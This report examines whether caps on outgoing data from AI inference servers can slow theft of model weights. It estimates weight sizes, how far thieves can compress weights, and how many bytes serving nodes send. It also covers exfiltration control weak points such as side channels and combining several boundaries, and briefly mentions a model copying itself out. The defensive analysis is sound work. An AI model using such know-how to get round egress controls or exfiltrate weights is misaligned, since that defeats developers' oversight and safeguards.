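# How much text AI inference servers send out, compared with the size of the model weights

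## Why compare a model's output with the size of its weights?

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and writes more of it. Its abilities come from its weights, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, that training has adjusted so that the program predicts text well. The weights take up hundreds of gigabytes (GB) to several terabytes (TB) of storage. A gigabyte is a billion bytes, and a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without its developer.

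The text a model writes is tiny compared with its weights. Models handle text in tokens, which average about four characters of English. A plain character takes one byte, so a token is about four bytes, excluding network overhead. A 500-token answer is about 2,000 bytes, and a terabyte would hold about 500 million such answers.

Companies that sell access to a model run it on serving nodes. A serving node is one server, or one tightly linked rack, whose accelerator chips hold the weights in memory and do the arithmetic. The node first reads the user's prompt, a phase called prefill, and then produces the answer token by token, a phase called decode. Only decode produces text to send back, since the user already has the prompt. A node usually generates answers for many users at once, and the number in progress is its batch size. A provider's fleet is all the serving nodes it runs, usually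 at several sites.

Egress is data leaving a node, a site or a protected network. Limiting it requires choosing a boundary, the point at which equipment counts and limits outgoing data. The boundary can be around one node, one site or the whole fleet. An output cap is the maximum number of bytes that may cross the boundary per second or per day. Whether a cap can be loose enough for customers and still tight enough to hinder theft of the weights depends largely on how much output customers need compared with the size of the weights.

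### What a thief gains

Training a leading model is expensive, and RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes the resulting weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. Someone who steals the weights avoids those investments and pays only for the theft.

Developers worry at least as much about losing the safeguards. A company that serves a model from its own machines can monitor how people use it, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Anthropic argued in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that someone with stolen weights could run the model on outside hardware, without this monitoring, and query it for as long as they liked. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds that a thief may also be able to remove the safeguards trained into the model. Google's security measures are also meant to guard against a model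 copying itself out of the company's systems.

Encryption protects model weights less than one might expect. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* points out that a developer has to decrypt the weights and load them onto working machines before they are of any use. If the model is sold to the public, those machines answer requests from the internet all day. An attacker who gains full control of one may therefore find the weights there in usable form, but would still have to get them out.

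### Large file, small answers

Most data that hackers try to steal is small. An encryption key takes up a few kilobytes and an archive of emails or source code perhaps a gigabyte, so either can be sent out unnoticed among ordinary traffic in minutes. Model weights, by contrast, are enormous, and the servers that hold them normally send out little data. A limit on outgoing bytes can therefore slow the theft of weights even when the attacker controls the server, as long as the attacker does not control the equipment that enforces the limit.

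The basic formula is a single division:

minimum transfer time = size of the weights / permitted rate

If outgoing data is capped at 100 GB a day, sending out 1 TB of weights takes at least 10 days. Over an uncapped connection of 10 gigabits per second, it would take about 13 minutes. The cap does almost nothing to protect smaller secrets, since a gigabyte of source code would take less than 15 minutes to send at the same average rate of 100 GB a day.

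The result is a minimum because it assumes the thief can use the entire allowance. Customers' answers use up part of it, and a thief who wants to stay hidden will probably take less than the rest. But the formula also makes assumptions that favour the defender. It treats the size of the file as fixed, although a thief may be able to compress it. It assumes that every byte passes the point where the counting happens, so it doesn't cover someone who walks out with a disk. It also assumes a single boundary. If copies of the weights sit behind several boundaries and the thief has broken into all of them, the thief can send a different part of the file through each, and the permitted rates add up.

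### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt set out the argument in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in February 2024 by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of a protected system. Greenblatt pessimistically assumed that the attacker has totally compromised the servers that run the model, so he placed the defence outside those servers, on the network cables.

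Greenblatt sketched a data centre to go with it, with thick concrete walls and one entrance for people, electricity and data cables. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, surrounds the equipment, and guards search everyone who leaves. Optical splitters on the outgoing fibres feed several separate counters. Some of these could come from a different manufacturing process, in case the usual hardware contains a backdoor, and could have no network connection, only a screen for staff to read. The outgoing cable would be physically unable to carry data quickly, so moving the weights would take a long time even if every counter failed.

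This approach is appealing because counting bytes is simple. Securing a serving node means securing a lot of complicated software that changes often, whereas a counter on a cable does one thing, and a developer could build several from scratch. Greenblatt noted that side channels complicate this, because they can send signals without extra data, for example by varying the timing of messages. He thought defenders could keep these negligible, though perhaps only by protecting the computers that operate the cable as well as the counters.

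The plan works best if the model's total legitimate output is smaller than its weights over the whole period the developer needs to protect them. Greenblatt expected the total to exceed the weights by no more than a few orders of magnitude, and he proposed ways to shrink it, chiefly compression using a weaker model. He also argued that a cap has some value even when the total is larger, because a thief would need a substantial share of all outgoing traffic for a long time. That many fake requests would be hard to hide, and hiding data inside real customers' answers risks making the answers visibly worse.

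In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that the proposal could, relatively cheaply, force attackers to defeat the data centre's physical security to get the weights. He estimated about a 60% chance that serious work on compressing and restricting uploads would provide a useful line of defence, even without strong guarantees. He wrote that he is not a security expert, that he spent about four hours on the post, on top of 30 to 50 hours of thought and discussion, and that no specialist had reviewed it. He credited colleagues with many of the ideas. The main uncertainty he named was the ratio of the tokens a model generates to the number of its parameters (its individual weights), and he expected that only the AI laboratories had the data to settle it.

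One of Greenblatt's own objections is that even a perfect cap would not stop an attacker who controls the servers from running the model in place, without monitoring. He considered this probably much less bad than losing the weights, since the developer might eventually notice and end it but could not recall a stolen copy.

### What the laboratories have said

Anthropic adopted a version of the idea, which it called "egress bandwidth controls", in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). This is the third tier in its safety policy, which requires stricter protections as models become more capable. Anthropic had not established that the model needed ASL-3 but could not rule it out. The tier brought more than 100 new security controls. Most of those that Anthropic described in detail follow established practice, such as requiring a second employee to approve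 any access to the weights, but it singled out the bandwidth controls as unusual and called them experimental.

The announcement, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, explains the mechanism in much the same terms as Greenblatt. The controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights, which makes the size of the weights an advantage for the defender. Unusual bandwidth use can also reveal a theft in progress, and security systems can then block the traffic. But Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" and expected their main benefit to come "over time", with limits so low that "exfiltrating model weights before being detected is very difficult", even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. The smaller benefit it had already seen was that building the controls forced it to learn how data leaves its internal systems, which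 helped it detect and respond to intrusions. Anthropic also described the limits as a step towards airgapped networks, which have no outside connection, in case weights eventually need them.

By February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* listed the limits first among ten notable controls. Anthropic wrote that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". This claim is weaker than the previous year's goal, and Anthropic gave no rate or transfer time. The report also mentions automatic tests that check, among other things, that two nodes cannot exchange traffic if they are not supposed to. A cap needs such checks because a single forgotten route around the boundary makes the formula meaningless.

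The security blog rud.is describes the next edition in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Egress limits were again among ten listed controls, but Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the limits carry a serious exception. Anthropic also expected weight security to get harder, partly because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security is uneven. This affects egress limits in particular because every environment that holds the weights needs its own limit, and customers can reach Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic directly. Anthropic requires equivalent security from its partners, but the examples of required controls it listed in 2025 do not include a bandwidth limit.

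The scope of ASL-3 is another reason for caution. ASL-3 covers criminal groups, corporate spies and similar attackers, but not states that target Anthropic specifically or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. An output cap is most useful against someone who has already taken over the servers, and the attackers best placed to do that are largely the ones ASL-3 doesn't cover.

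Other laboratories have been less specific. Google ties its security levels to a RAND scale whose top level, SL5, is meant to withstand the most capable states. For models that have substantially accelerated AI development, Google recommends level 3, which may include measures to "prevent data exfiltration". A bandwidth cap would fit that description, but Google does not name one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) requires layered defences for highly capable models, including network segmentation, workload isolation and encryption, but does not mention a cap on outgoing data.

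OpenAI listed egress restrictions among its defences in December 2025, but the term is ambiguous. It can mean rules about where data may go, which are common in corporate networks and need not limit how much data goes to a permitted destination. In August 2026 the company tightened security around its forthcoming model Astra, with restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights, according to *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026). *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek) reported that it was also preparing a new version of its framework. Laboratories have good reason to keep the details of their defences private, so a public framework that doesn't mention a cap on outgoing data is weak evidence that the company has none. Without those details, outsiders have to work out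 from other figures what a cap could achieve.

### What the answer depends on

The permitted rate in the formula is not a free choice, because a cap that blocks paying customers will not last long. It has to exceed the highest legitimate load on the boundary by some margin. The factor by which it does so is the headroom, and the formula becomes:

minimum transfer time = size of the weights / (headroom × peak legitimate output)

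Suppose a model's weights take up 1 TB and a node's legitimate output peaks at 10 GB a day, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. Running constantly at that peak, the node would send out as much data as the weights contain in 100 days. This is its weight-equivalent time, which doesn't depend on any output cap. With a headroom of 10, the cap is 10 times the peak, or 100 GB a day, and a thief would need at least 10 days to send out the weights.

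If a hundred such nodes sit behind a single boundary, legitimate output reaches 1 TB a day, the same headroom gives a cap of 10 TB a day, and the minimum time to send out the weights falls to 2.4 hours. Output therefore has to be considered separately for a node and for a fleet, because the case for a cap can look strong around one node and hopeless around the whole fleet.

The time needed to transfer stolen weights is their size divided by the cap on outgoing data, and compression can reduce both. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, so smaller is better. A thief who compresses the weights at a ratio of 0.5 halves the transfer time, but a provider who compresses its answers at the same ratio can halve the cap, which doubles the transfer time.

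Whether 10 days is long or short depends on how quickly the defender cuts the connection after the theft begins. A team that needs two days would stop the 10-day transfer with at most a fifth of the weights gone. If the transfer took 2.4 hours, the thief would have had the complete file for most of those two days.

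## How many bytes would a thief have to move?

The size of a model's weights is a simple product:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers traditionally stored each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. An 8-bit number takes one byte and a 4-bit number half a byte, so a trillion-parameter model occupies 2 TB, 1 TB or 500 GB depending on the format. Converting to a shorter format, called quantisation, rounds each parameter to one of a smaller set of values. An 8-bit format allows 256 values, and a 4-bit format only 16. The rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, but shorter numbers need less memory and let the chips work faster, so providers have good commercial reasons to shrink their own models.

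DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient example because the Chinese company DeepSeek published its weights. The model has 671 billion parameters in an 8-bit format, so it takes up about 671 GB. R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, is the same size. At 16 bits the same parameters would take up 1.34 TB, and at 4 bits about 336 GB. The download is slightly larger because it includes another 14 billion parameters for a module that predicts more than one token ahead. The main model runs without this module, so a thief would not need to copy it.

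### The largest open models

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, has moved from 8 bits per parameter to 4 over the past year and a half. Its Kimi K2 had a trillion parameters and a download size of 959 GB, or close to one byte per parameter, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*. Four months later, the company released a reasoning version with the same number of parameters in a 4-bit format (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*).

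The next generation was much larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, again at 4 bits, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 TB. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives the same parameter count for the company's current model, which would need at least 1.4 TB at 4 bits. The August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro is an 893 GB download, according to Willison (2026) in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*. He rounded its parameter count to 1.7 trillion, while NVIDIA (2026) gives 1.65 trillion.

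| Model | Total parameters | Used for each token | Download | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | about 685 GB, with the extra module | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 959 GB | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August 2026) | 1.65 trillion | 49 billion | 893 GB | 0.54 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,560 GB | 0.56 |

The two newest models take slightly more than half a byte per parameter, partly because 4-bit formats store a shared scale factor with each small group of weights. In Kimi K3's format, 32 weights share one 8-bit factor, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight. Developers also keep the more sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 8-bit numbers in its attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, and 4-bit numbers in most of the rest (Shan, Quilici and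 Chen, 2026, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*).

Parameter counts have therefore grown much faster than file sizes. V4 Pro has about two and a half times as many parameters as V3, but its download is only 30% larger.

The copy on a particular server can be larger than the published file. Shan and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X chip could at first run V4 Pro only with every weight at 8 bits, which would take about 1.6 TB. The 4-bit version worked there some weeks later. The larger size offers little protection, because a thief can round the 8-bit copy to 4 bits before sending it, and the loss in accuracy may be negligible. NVIDIA tested an 8-bit and a 4-bit version of V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and they scored 89.49% and 89.33%. That was a mild test, since DeepSeek had already released most of the model's weights in 4 bits, but it suggests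 that 4 bits per parameter is a sensible starting point for estimating how much a thief must move.

### Why the unused parameters count

All four models in the table use only a small part of their weights for each token. They are mixture-of-experts models, which divide most layers into many parallel blocks, called experts, and use a small router to pick a few for each token. Kimi K3 picks 16 of its 896 experts, so a token passes through 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, or just under 4%.

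A thief would need much more than 4% of the file, because the router chooses experts again for every token in every layer, and even a short conversation draws on many different ones. A copy without most of the experts would fail almost at once. A thief who cared about a single subject could perhaps leave out the experts that rarely handle it, though the damage would be hard to predict. The only real exception is when a company runs a public model with a small private adapter, because the adapter can be thousands of times smaller than the model and is the only secret part.

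The design helps the defender in one respect, because it lets the total number of parameters grow faster than the arithmetic per token. From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3, the total grew about 4.2-fold, while the number used per token grew only 2.8-fold. But the move from 8 bits per parameter to 4 more than cancelled this gain, so the download grew only about 2.3-fold.

### What the makers of closed models have disclosed

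Outsiders know much less about the size of the models that thieves would most want. Anthropic wrote of "multi-terabyte" weights in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was its most capable model, but it did not tie the phrase to that model or give a parameter count or format. Two terabytes could hold a trillion parameters at 16 bits or four trillion at 4 bits. In the days of Claude 2, VentureBeat's *why anthropic and openai are obsessed with securing llm model weights* described Claude's weights as a "terabyte-sized file". Anthropic's phrase suggests some growth since then, although a journalist's round figure is a weak baseline.

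Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, has said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters each and that Grok 5 has 6 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 1.5 TB for Grok 3 or Grok 4 and 3 TB for Grok 5. At 8 bits, they would take up twice as much. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, or 3.6 TB, for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI did not supply those figures.

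These figures are at least consistent with one another. A leading closed model probably takes up between one and six terabytes in the form its developer serves, the same order of magnitude as the largest open models.

### Why the stored size is an upper bound

A thief can usefully compress the weights much more than a provider can. A provider's servers read the weights again for every token they produce, so the provider can only use formats that chips process quickly. A thief has to unpack the compressed copy only once, after smuggling it out, and can then repair some of the damage from compression by training the model further.

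Brown and colleagues compressed two small open models from the Qwen2 family, retrained them briefly and measured their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 7.9 times | 55.5% |
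| | 1.15 | 13.9 times | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 27.6 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5.3 times | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7.1 times | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 10.7 times | 48.5% |

At 1.15 bits, the smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost only 1.6 percentage points. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer to 14. The retraining used a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the model's original training data. They also gave the same retraining to a model with random weights, and it scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

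The result is somewhat worse than MMLU suggests, however. Brown and colleagues also tested how well the models predict ordinary web text, and the average error rose from 3.28 nats (a logarithmic unit of information) for the original to 3.69 for the 1.15-bit model. This means the 1.15-bit model gave the correct next token about a third less probability. The researchers did not test whether it could still write working programs or carry out long tasks, which are much of what makes a leading model worth stealing.

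The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did considerably worse. At 3 bits it lost five points and did no better than an existing compression method designed for efficient serving. At 1.5 bits it lost 22 points. It received only 50 million tokens of retraining, a twentieth of what the smaller model got. More retraining might have closed much of the gap, but the experiment cannot show whether it would have.

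The paper's abstract gives a compression range of 16 to 100 times, and the upper end rests on different evidence. For Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to run full evaluations, so they measured only how far the compressed weights differed from the originals. The difference stayed very small down to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction, and they concluded that such compression may be possible. They also found that the difference was smaller for larger models within Pythia, a family of small research models, and took this as evidence that larger models compress better.

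There are reasons to doubt the extrapolation. The measure is a plain mean squared error, which also falls if the weights themselves are smaller numbers, as they often are in larger networks. A small absolute error may then still be large relative to the weights. Information theory gives a rough idea of how much can survive. If the weights were independent, normally distributed numbers, then with R bits for each of them, the remaining error would be at least

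2^(−2R) of the original variance

At 4 bits that is 0.4%, at 1.15 bits about 20%, and at 0.1 bits about 87%. Real weights are not independent, and a good method can do better than this by exploiting the patterns among them. But at 0.1 bits, either the patterns would have to be very strong or the retraining would have to rebuild most of the model.

A developer can also train a model so that its weights compress less well. Brown and colleagues tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but it made the weights only 3–10% harder to compress, which is a small effect compared with a possible 14-fold reduction.

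### From small models to very large ones

The paper has no results for the case that matters most, a trillion-parameter model that already runs at 4 bits. Its headline ratios start from 16 bits, so they need converting before they apply to such a model. Going from about 4.3 bits per weight to 1.15 shrinks the file by a factor of 3.7. Dividing Kimi K3's 1.56 TB by 16 would count the saving from 16 bits to about 4 twice.

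It is unclear whether very large models could be compressed even to 1.15 bits. The developer's own rounding may already have used some of the room for compression. The later stages of Kimi K3's training used weights already rounded to 4 bits, so the model learned to work with coarse weights and may not tolerate further compression as well as a 16-bit model tolerates its first.

On the other hand, Qwen2-1.5B was probably unusually hard to compress for its size. It was trained on 7 trillion tokens, or nearly 5,000 per parameter. At that rate, a model the size of Kimi K3 would need more than 13 quadrillion tokens, far more text than any developer has. Large models therefore have more parameters per training token, which may leave more redundancy for a thief to remove. On balance, they probably compress at least as well as the small ones, but this is a guess.

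Larger stolen models are also harder to repair. Retraining 1.5 billion parameters takes very little hardware, but retraining trillions takes a cluster that can hold the whole model and the working data for training. A state could manage this, but many criminal groups could not. The thief would also lack the developer's training data, which may matter most for the skills that developers add late in training.

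Free models limit how much damage from compression a thief would accept. In Moonshot AI's own comparison, the free model Kimi K3 scored 67.5 on the programming test DeepSWE, and Claude Fable 5 scored 70.0. The gap was wider on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, where they scored 43.5 and 53.3 without tools. Points on different tests are not interchangeable, but a stolen model that lost about nine points, as Qwen2-7B did at 2.26 bits, might be hardly better than one anybody can download. A thief who wants the most capable model available therefore has reason to compress cautiously.

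### A working range

A model's effective size is the number of bytes a thief must send out to get something useful. Three values of effective size cover most of the uncertainty about how large leading models are and how far they can be compressed.

| Case | Leading closed model | DeepSeek-V3/R1 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 TB | 671 GB | No compression by the thief: 6 trillion parameters at 4 bits, or V3's published 8-bit weights |
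| Middle | 1 TB | 250 GB | 3 bits per parameter, with 2.8 trillion parameters for the leading model |
| Low | 200 GB | 50 GB | 0.58 bits per parameter, with the same parameter counts as in the middle case |

The middle case is the most plausible for a thief who wants to keep most of the model's quality. Three bits per parameter is only a little below what providers already use, and Qwen2-7B lost five points at that level with very little retraining. The low case assumes that the strongest compression in the experiments works on a model nearly 2,000 times larger than the one Brown and colleagues tried it on, and that the thief accepts a clear loss of quality. They assumed about the same level, half a bit per parameter, in their own simulated thefts and called it extreme. At 0.1 bits per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would shrink to 35 GB, but there is little reason to plan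 around that level without a working example.

For a leading model, the high and low cases differ by a factor of 15, so a cap that would make the transfer take a month in the high case would make it take only two days in the low case.

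## How many bytes a second does one serving node send out?

A serving node's output in bytes per second is the number of tokens it generates per second multiplied by the bytes it sends per token. Engineers often publish the token rate because it largely determines the cost of producing a token. They seldom discuss the bytes sent per token, which can change the node's output more than a hundredfold.

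### From tokens to bytes

To the model, a token is a number: its place in a fixed list called the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, picking one of them takes

log2(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

so 17 bits, or slightly more than two bytes, can identify any token. A node could send out only these numbers and leave another machine to look up the text.

Sending the text itself takes more. The usual estimate is four bytes per token, but the figure varies with the language. DeepSeek's *Token 用量计算*, a Chinese help page on counting tokens, gives a rule of thumb of 0.3 tokens per English character and 0.6 per Chinese character. That is 3.3 bytes per token in English and about 5 in Chinese, because the standard encoding uses three bytes for most Chinese characters. Four bytes is a fair figure for a mix of the two.

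Servers usually send customers far more bytes than the text itself contains. Programs reach a model through an application programming interface (API), and many ask for a stream, in which the server sends each piece of the answer as soon as the model produces it. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* includes an example stream of a ten-token greeting, which is 37 bytes of text. The server sends each token in its own message, along with the answer's 36-character identifier, the time, the model's name and several empty fields. The message containing " help", which is five bytes including the space, is 290 bytes long. With its opening and closing messages, the stream is about 3,650 bytes, nearly 100 times the size of the text. If each message also travels in its own network packet, the network and encryption headers add roughly another 80 bytes per token.

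OpenAI's *Streaming events* describes a padding field, on by default, that adds bytes to even out the size of the messages. Without padding, an eavesdropper may be able to guess words from the lengths of the encrypted messages. Customers of either company can also ask for up to 20 likely alternatives to each token, with their probabilities, which would bring a streamed token to roughly 1,700 bytes.

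Most of this overhead comes from sending tokens one at a time. When DeepSeek sends a complete answer in one message, the wrapping takes about 450 bytes, however long the answer is. A 500-token answer would be about 2,450 bytes, compared with about 145,000 bytes as a stream.

The node can send plain text or token numbers to a gateway outside the boundary, and the gateway can add the wrapping customers expect. The calculations below therefore use four bytes per token unless otherwise noted. A provider that adds the wrapping inside the boundary would need a cap about 70 times higher to serve the same customers.

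Four bytes per token can also be too high, because some tokens never reach the customer. Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer. DeepSeek's API returns these notes in a separate field, but OpenAI's stream format includes only a count of the reasoning tokens for billing and has no field for their text. A large part of what the model writes may therefore never be sent to the customer.

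### Why a node answers many users at once

To produce a token, the chips have to read from memory every weight the token uses. They can do the arithmetic faster than they can fetch the weights, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips read from memory, usually limits decoding speed.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, runs a public benchmark of inference speed called InferenceX. Its *InferenceX Articles* works through an example with GLM-5, an open Chinese model that needs about 21 GB of weights per token at 4 bits. A server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips can read 64 TB per second from memory, so a single user could receive at most about 3,000 tokens per second. Real servers fall far short of this because the chips lose time starting and coordinating thousands of small programs. The best result in the article for a single user, with software written for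 the purpose, was 494 tokens per second at 8 bits. That is about 2 kB of text per second from an entire server.

Once a chip has read a weight from memory, it can use it for the next token of every answer in the batch, so serving a hundred users takes much less than a hundred times as much chip time as serving one. Mixture-of-experts models save less in small batches, because different tokens use different experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes that the weights DeepSeek-V3 has to read at first grow almost in proportion to the batch, from 37 billion parameters for one token towards the full 671 billion. Once a batch uses nearly all the weights, adding users hardly increases the amount read, so these models need very large batches to run efficiently.

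A server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips can read 38.4 TB per second from memory. It needs about 17.5 milliseconds to read all 671 GB of DeepSeek-V3's weights, so it can complete at most 57 steps per second. If each step adds one token to each of 700 answers, the ceiling is about 40,000 tokens per second. The real figure is lower, partly because the chips must also read each user's cache, which holds intermediate results for the conversation so far. The caches grow with the conversations and eventually fill the memory, which limits how many answers the server can generate at once.

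The total output is

output tokens per second = answers in progress × tokens per second per answer

and the provider can trade one factor against the other. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the throughput per chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. A node that sells fast answers therefore sends out much less than the same node selling cheap ones, and a cap has to allow for the slowest, most crowded setting the provider uses.

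Memory bandwidth also helps explain why large weights favour the defender. Suppose that the batch is large enough for each step to read all the weights. Let W be the size of the weights in bytes, M the memory bandwidth, B the batch size and b the bytes per token. A step takes at least W / M seconds and sends out B × b bytes, so

weight-equivalent time ≥ W² / (M × B × b)

With the same hardware and batch size, doubling the size of the weights quadruples the time a node takes to send out as many bytes as the weights contain, because there are twice as many bytes and the node sends them half as fast. In practice, a provider would give the larger model more chips, which would offset part of the increase.

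### DeepSeek's nodes in 2025

The best public figures from a real service come from DeepSeek's *Day 6*, which covers V3 and R1 over the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025. Each node had eight H800 chips, a version of NVIDIA's H100 made for the Chinese market. A node produced about 14,800 output tokens per second during decoding, and the average answer arrived at 20 to 22 tokens per second, so each node was working on about 700 answers at a time. The 14,800 excludes input tokens, which DeepSeek reports separately as 73,700 per second for a node doing prefill.

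At four bytes per token, the node sent out 59 kB of text per second, or about 5 GB a day. At that rate, it would take about 131 days to send as many bytes as there are in the 671 GB of weights. An uncapped link of 400 gigabits per second, a common speed in AI data centres, could carry the weights in about 13 seconds. The text uses about one millionth of such a link's capacity.

The format makes a large difference to this result:

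| What the node sends | Bytes per token | Output rate | Weight-equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | 2.1 | 31 kB/s | 247 days |
| Plain text | 4 | 59 kB/s | 131 days |
| Streamed messages | 290 | 4.3 MB/s | 1.8 days |

A thief who compressed the weights to 250 GB, the middle case for this model, would have to send out as much data as the node sends as text in 49 days. In the low case of 50 GB, it would be as much as the node sends as text in 10 days.

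These times assume that one node can send out the whole model, but none of DeepSeek's decoding nodes held all of it. DeepSeek spread each working copy over 18 nodes of eight chips each, or 144 chips. Most layers of V3 have 256 experts to choose from. DeepSeek added 32 duplicates to even out the load, and each chip held two experts per layer. One node therefore held at most 16 of the 256 experts in a layer, plus the parts of the model that every token uses.

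The published parameter counts are enough to work out how much that is. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token, with 8 of the 256 experts active, so the experts must account for about 654 billion parameters and the common parts for about 17 billion. The common parts plus a sixteenth of the experts come to about 57 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a node held at most 57 GB, less than a tenth of the model.

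A thief who controlled one node would therefore have only a fragment of the model, but a very fast network would connect that node to the ones holding the rest. Nodes that share a model exchange intermediate results for every token in nearly every layer. V3 represents a token internally as 7,168 numbers. In each of 58 layers, a node sends these to eight experts at one byte per number and receives the results at two bytes per number, for a total of roughly 10 MB per token. At 14,800 tokens per second, that is close to 150 GB per second for a single node, enough to carry the entire model in about five seconds.

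A tight cap on the output of one of these nodes would have stopped the service. The boundary has to enclose at least the whole group of 18 nodes. In practice it also has to enclose the prefill nodes that supply the group, because they send it each user's cache, which is much larger than the text. The group produced about 266,000 tokens, or 1.1 MB of text, a second, which gives a weight-equivalent time of 7.3 days. That is more realistic for DeepSeek's own system than 131 days, which applies to a node that can hold and run the whole model by itself.

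### What raises or lowers the rate

DeepSeek spread the model so widely mainly to make the batches larger. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, tested how much this helps by running V3 on servers with eight H100 chips each. With the experts spread over nine nodes, each node produced 22,282 tokens per second, 5.2 times as many as when the model ran on pairs of nodes, according to LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). The developers attributed most of the gain to batches four times as large, which fit in memory because each chip held fewer weights.

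At 89 kB per second, one of these nodes would take 87 days to send out as many bytes as the weights contain. The figure counts only output, because the developers tested decoding separately and assumed an unlimited supply of prompts that other nodes had already processed. It is also a peak reached under easy conditions, with prompts of 2,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's conversations averaged nearly 5,000. Each chip worked on 256 answers at once, or about 2,050 per node, so each user received about 11 tokens per second, half of DeepSeek's speed. When LMSYS halved the batch, doubled the length of the conversations and simulated another of DeepSeek's techniques, the node's rate fell to 17,373 tokens per second, much closer to DeepSeek's.

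Nodes with weaker chips send out less text, so they take longer to match the size of the weights. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 output tokens per second for a node with eight H20 chips, which have about a seventh of the H800's arithmetic speed. Such a node would send out 23 kB of text per second and take about 341 days to match the weights. The developers of vLLM, another open-source program, reported a higher rate, a sustained 2,200 tokens per second for each H200 chip. If all of these were output tokens, an eight-chip node would send out 70 kB per second.

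Many benchmarks count the tokens a node reads as well as those it writes. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982 tokens per second per chip when each user receives 50 tokens per second, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. This figure must include the prompts, because it matches SemiAnalysis' price of $0.34 per million "total tokens" at $1.22 per chip-hour. Output is therefore about a ninth of the total, or 109 tokens per second per chip, and an eight-chip node would send out about 3.5 kB of text per second. Treating all 982 tokens as output would set the cap nine times too high.

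### Measured traffic

Throughput figures show how many tokens a node generates, but not how many bytes cross the network. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the bytes directly in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. They were testing whether a limit on data between servers could prove that a company is answering users and not training a new model. The test relies on the fact that servers training a model together have to exchange huge updates, while servers that answer users independently do not.

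They started with an estimate for a rack of 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1. Based on SemiAnalysis's data, they assumed that each chip handles up to about 10,000 tokens per second, and they allowed two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB per second

At that rate, the output would match the 671 GB of weights in about 5.4 days, or 2.7 days at four bytes per token. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the estimate imprecise, but the imprecision hardly matters for their purpose because they estimate that training needs about 100,000 times as much traffic.

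Their experiment was much smaller. It used two servers, each with two A100 chips, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 GB per second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kB per second. In one text test, the servers received a request every two seconds and wrote answers of about 500 words. The answers alone would be about 1.5 kB per second. If the average of 10 kB applies to this test, most of the traffic was something else, probably prompts and message overhead.

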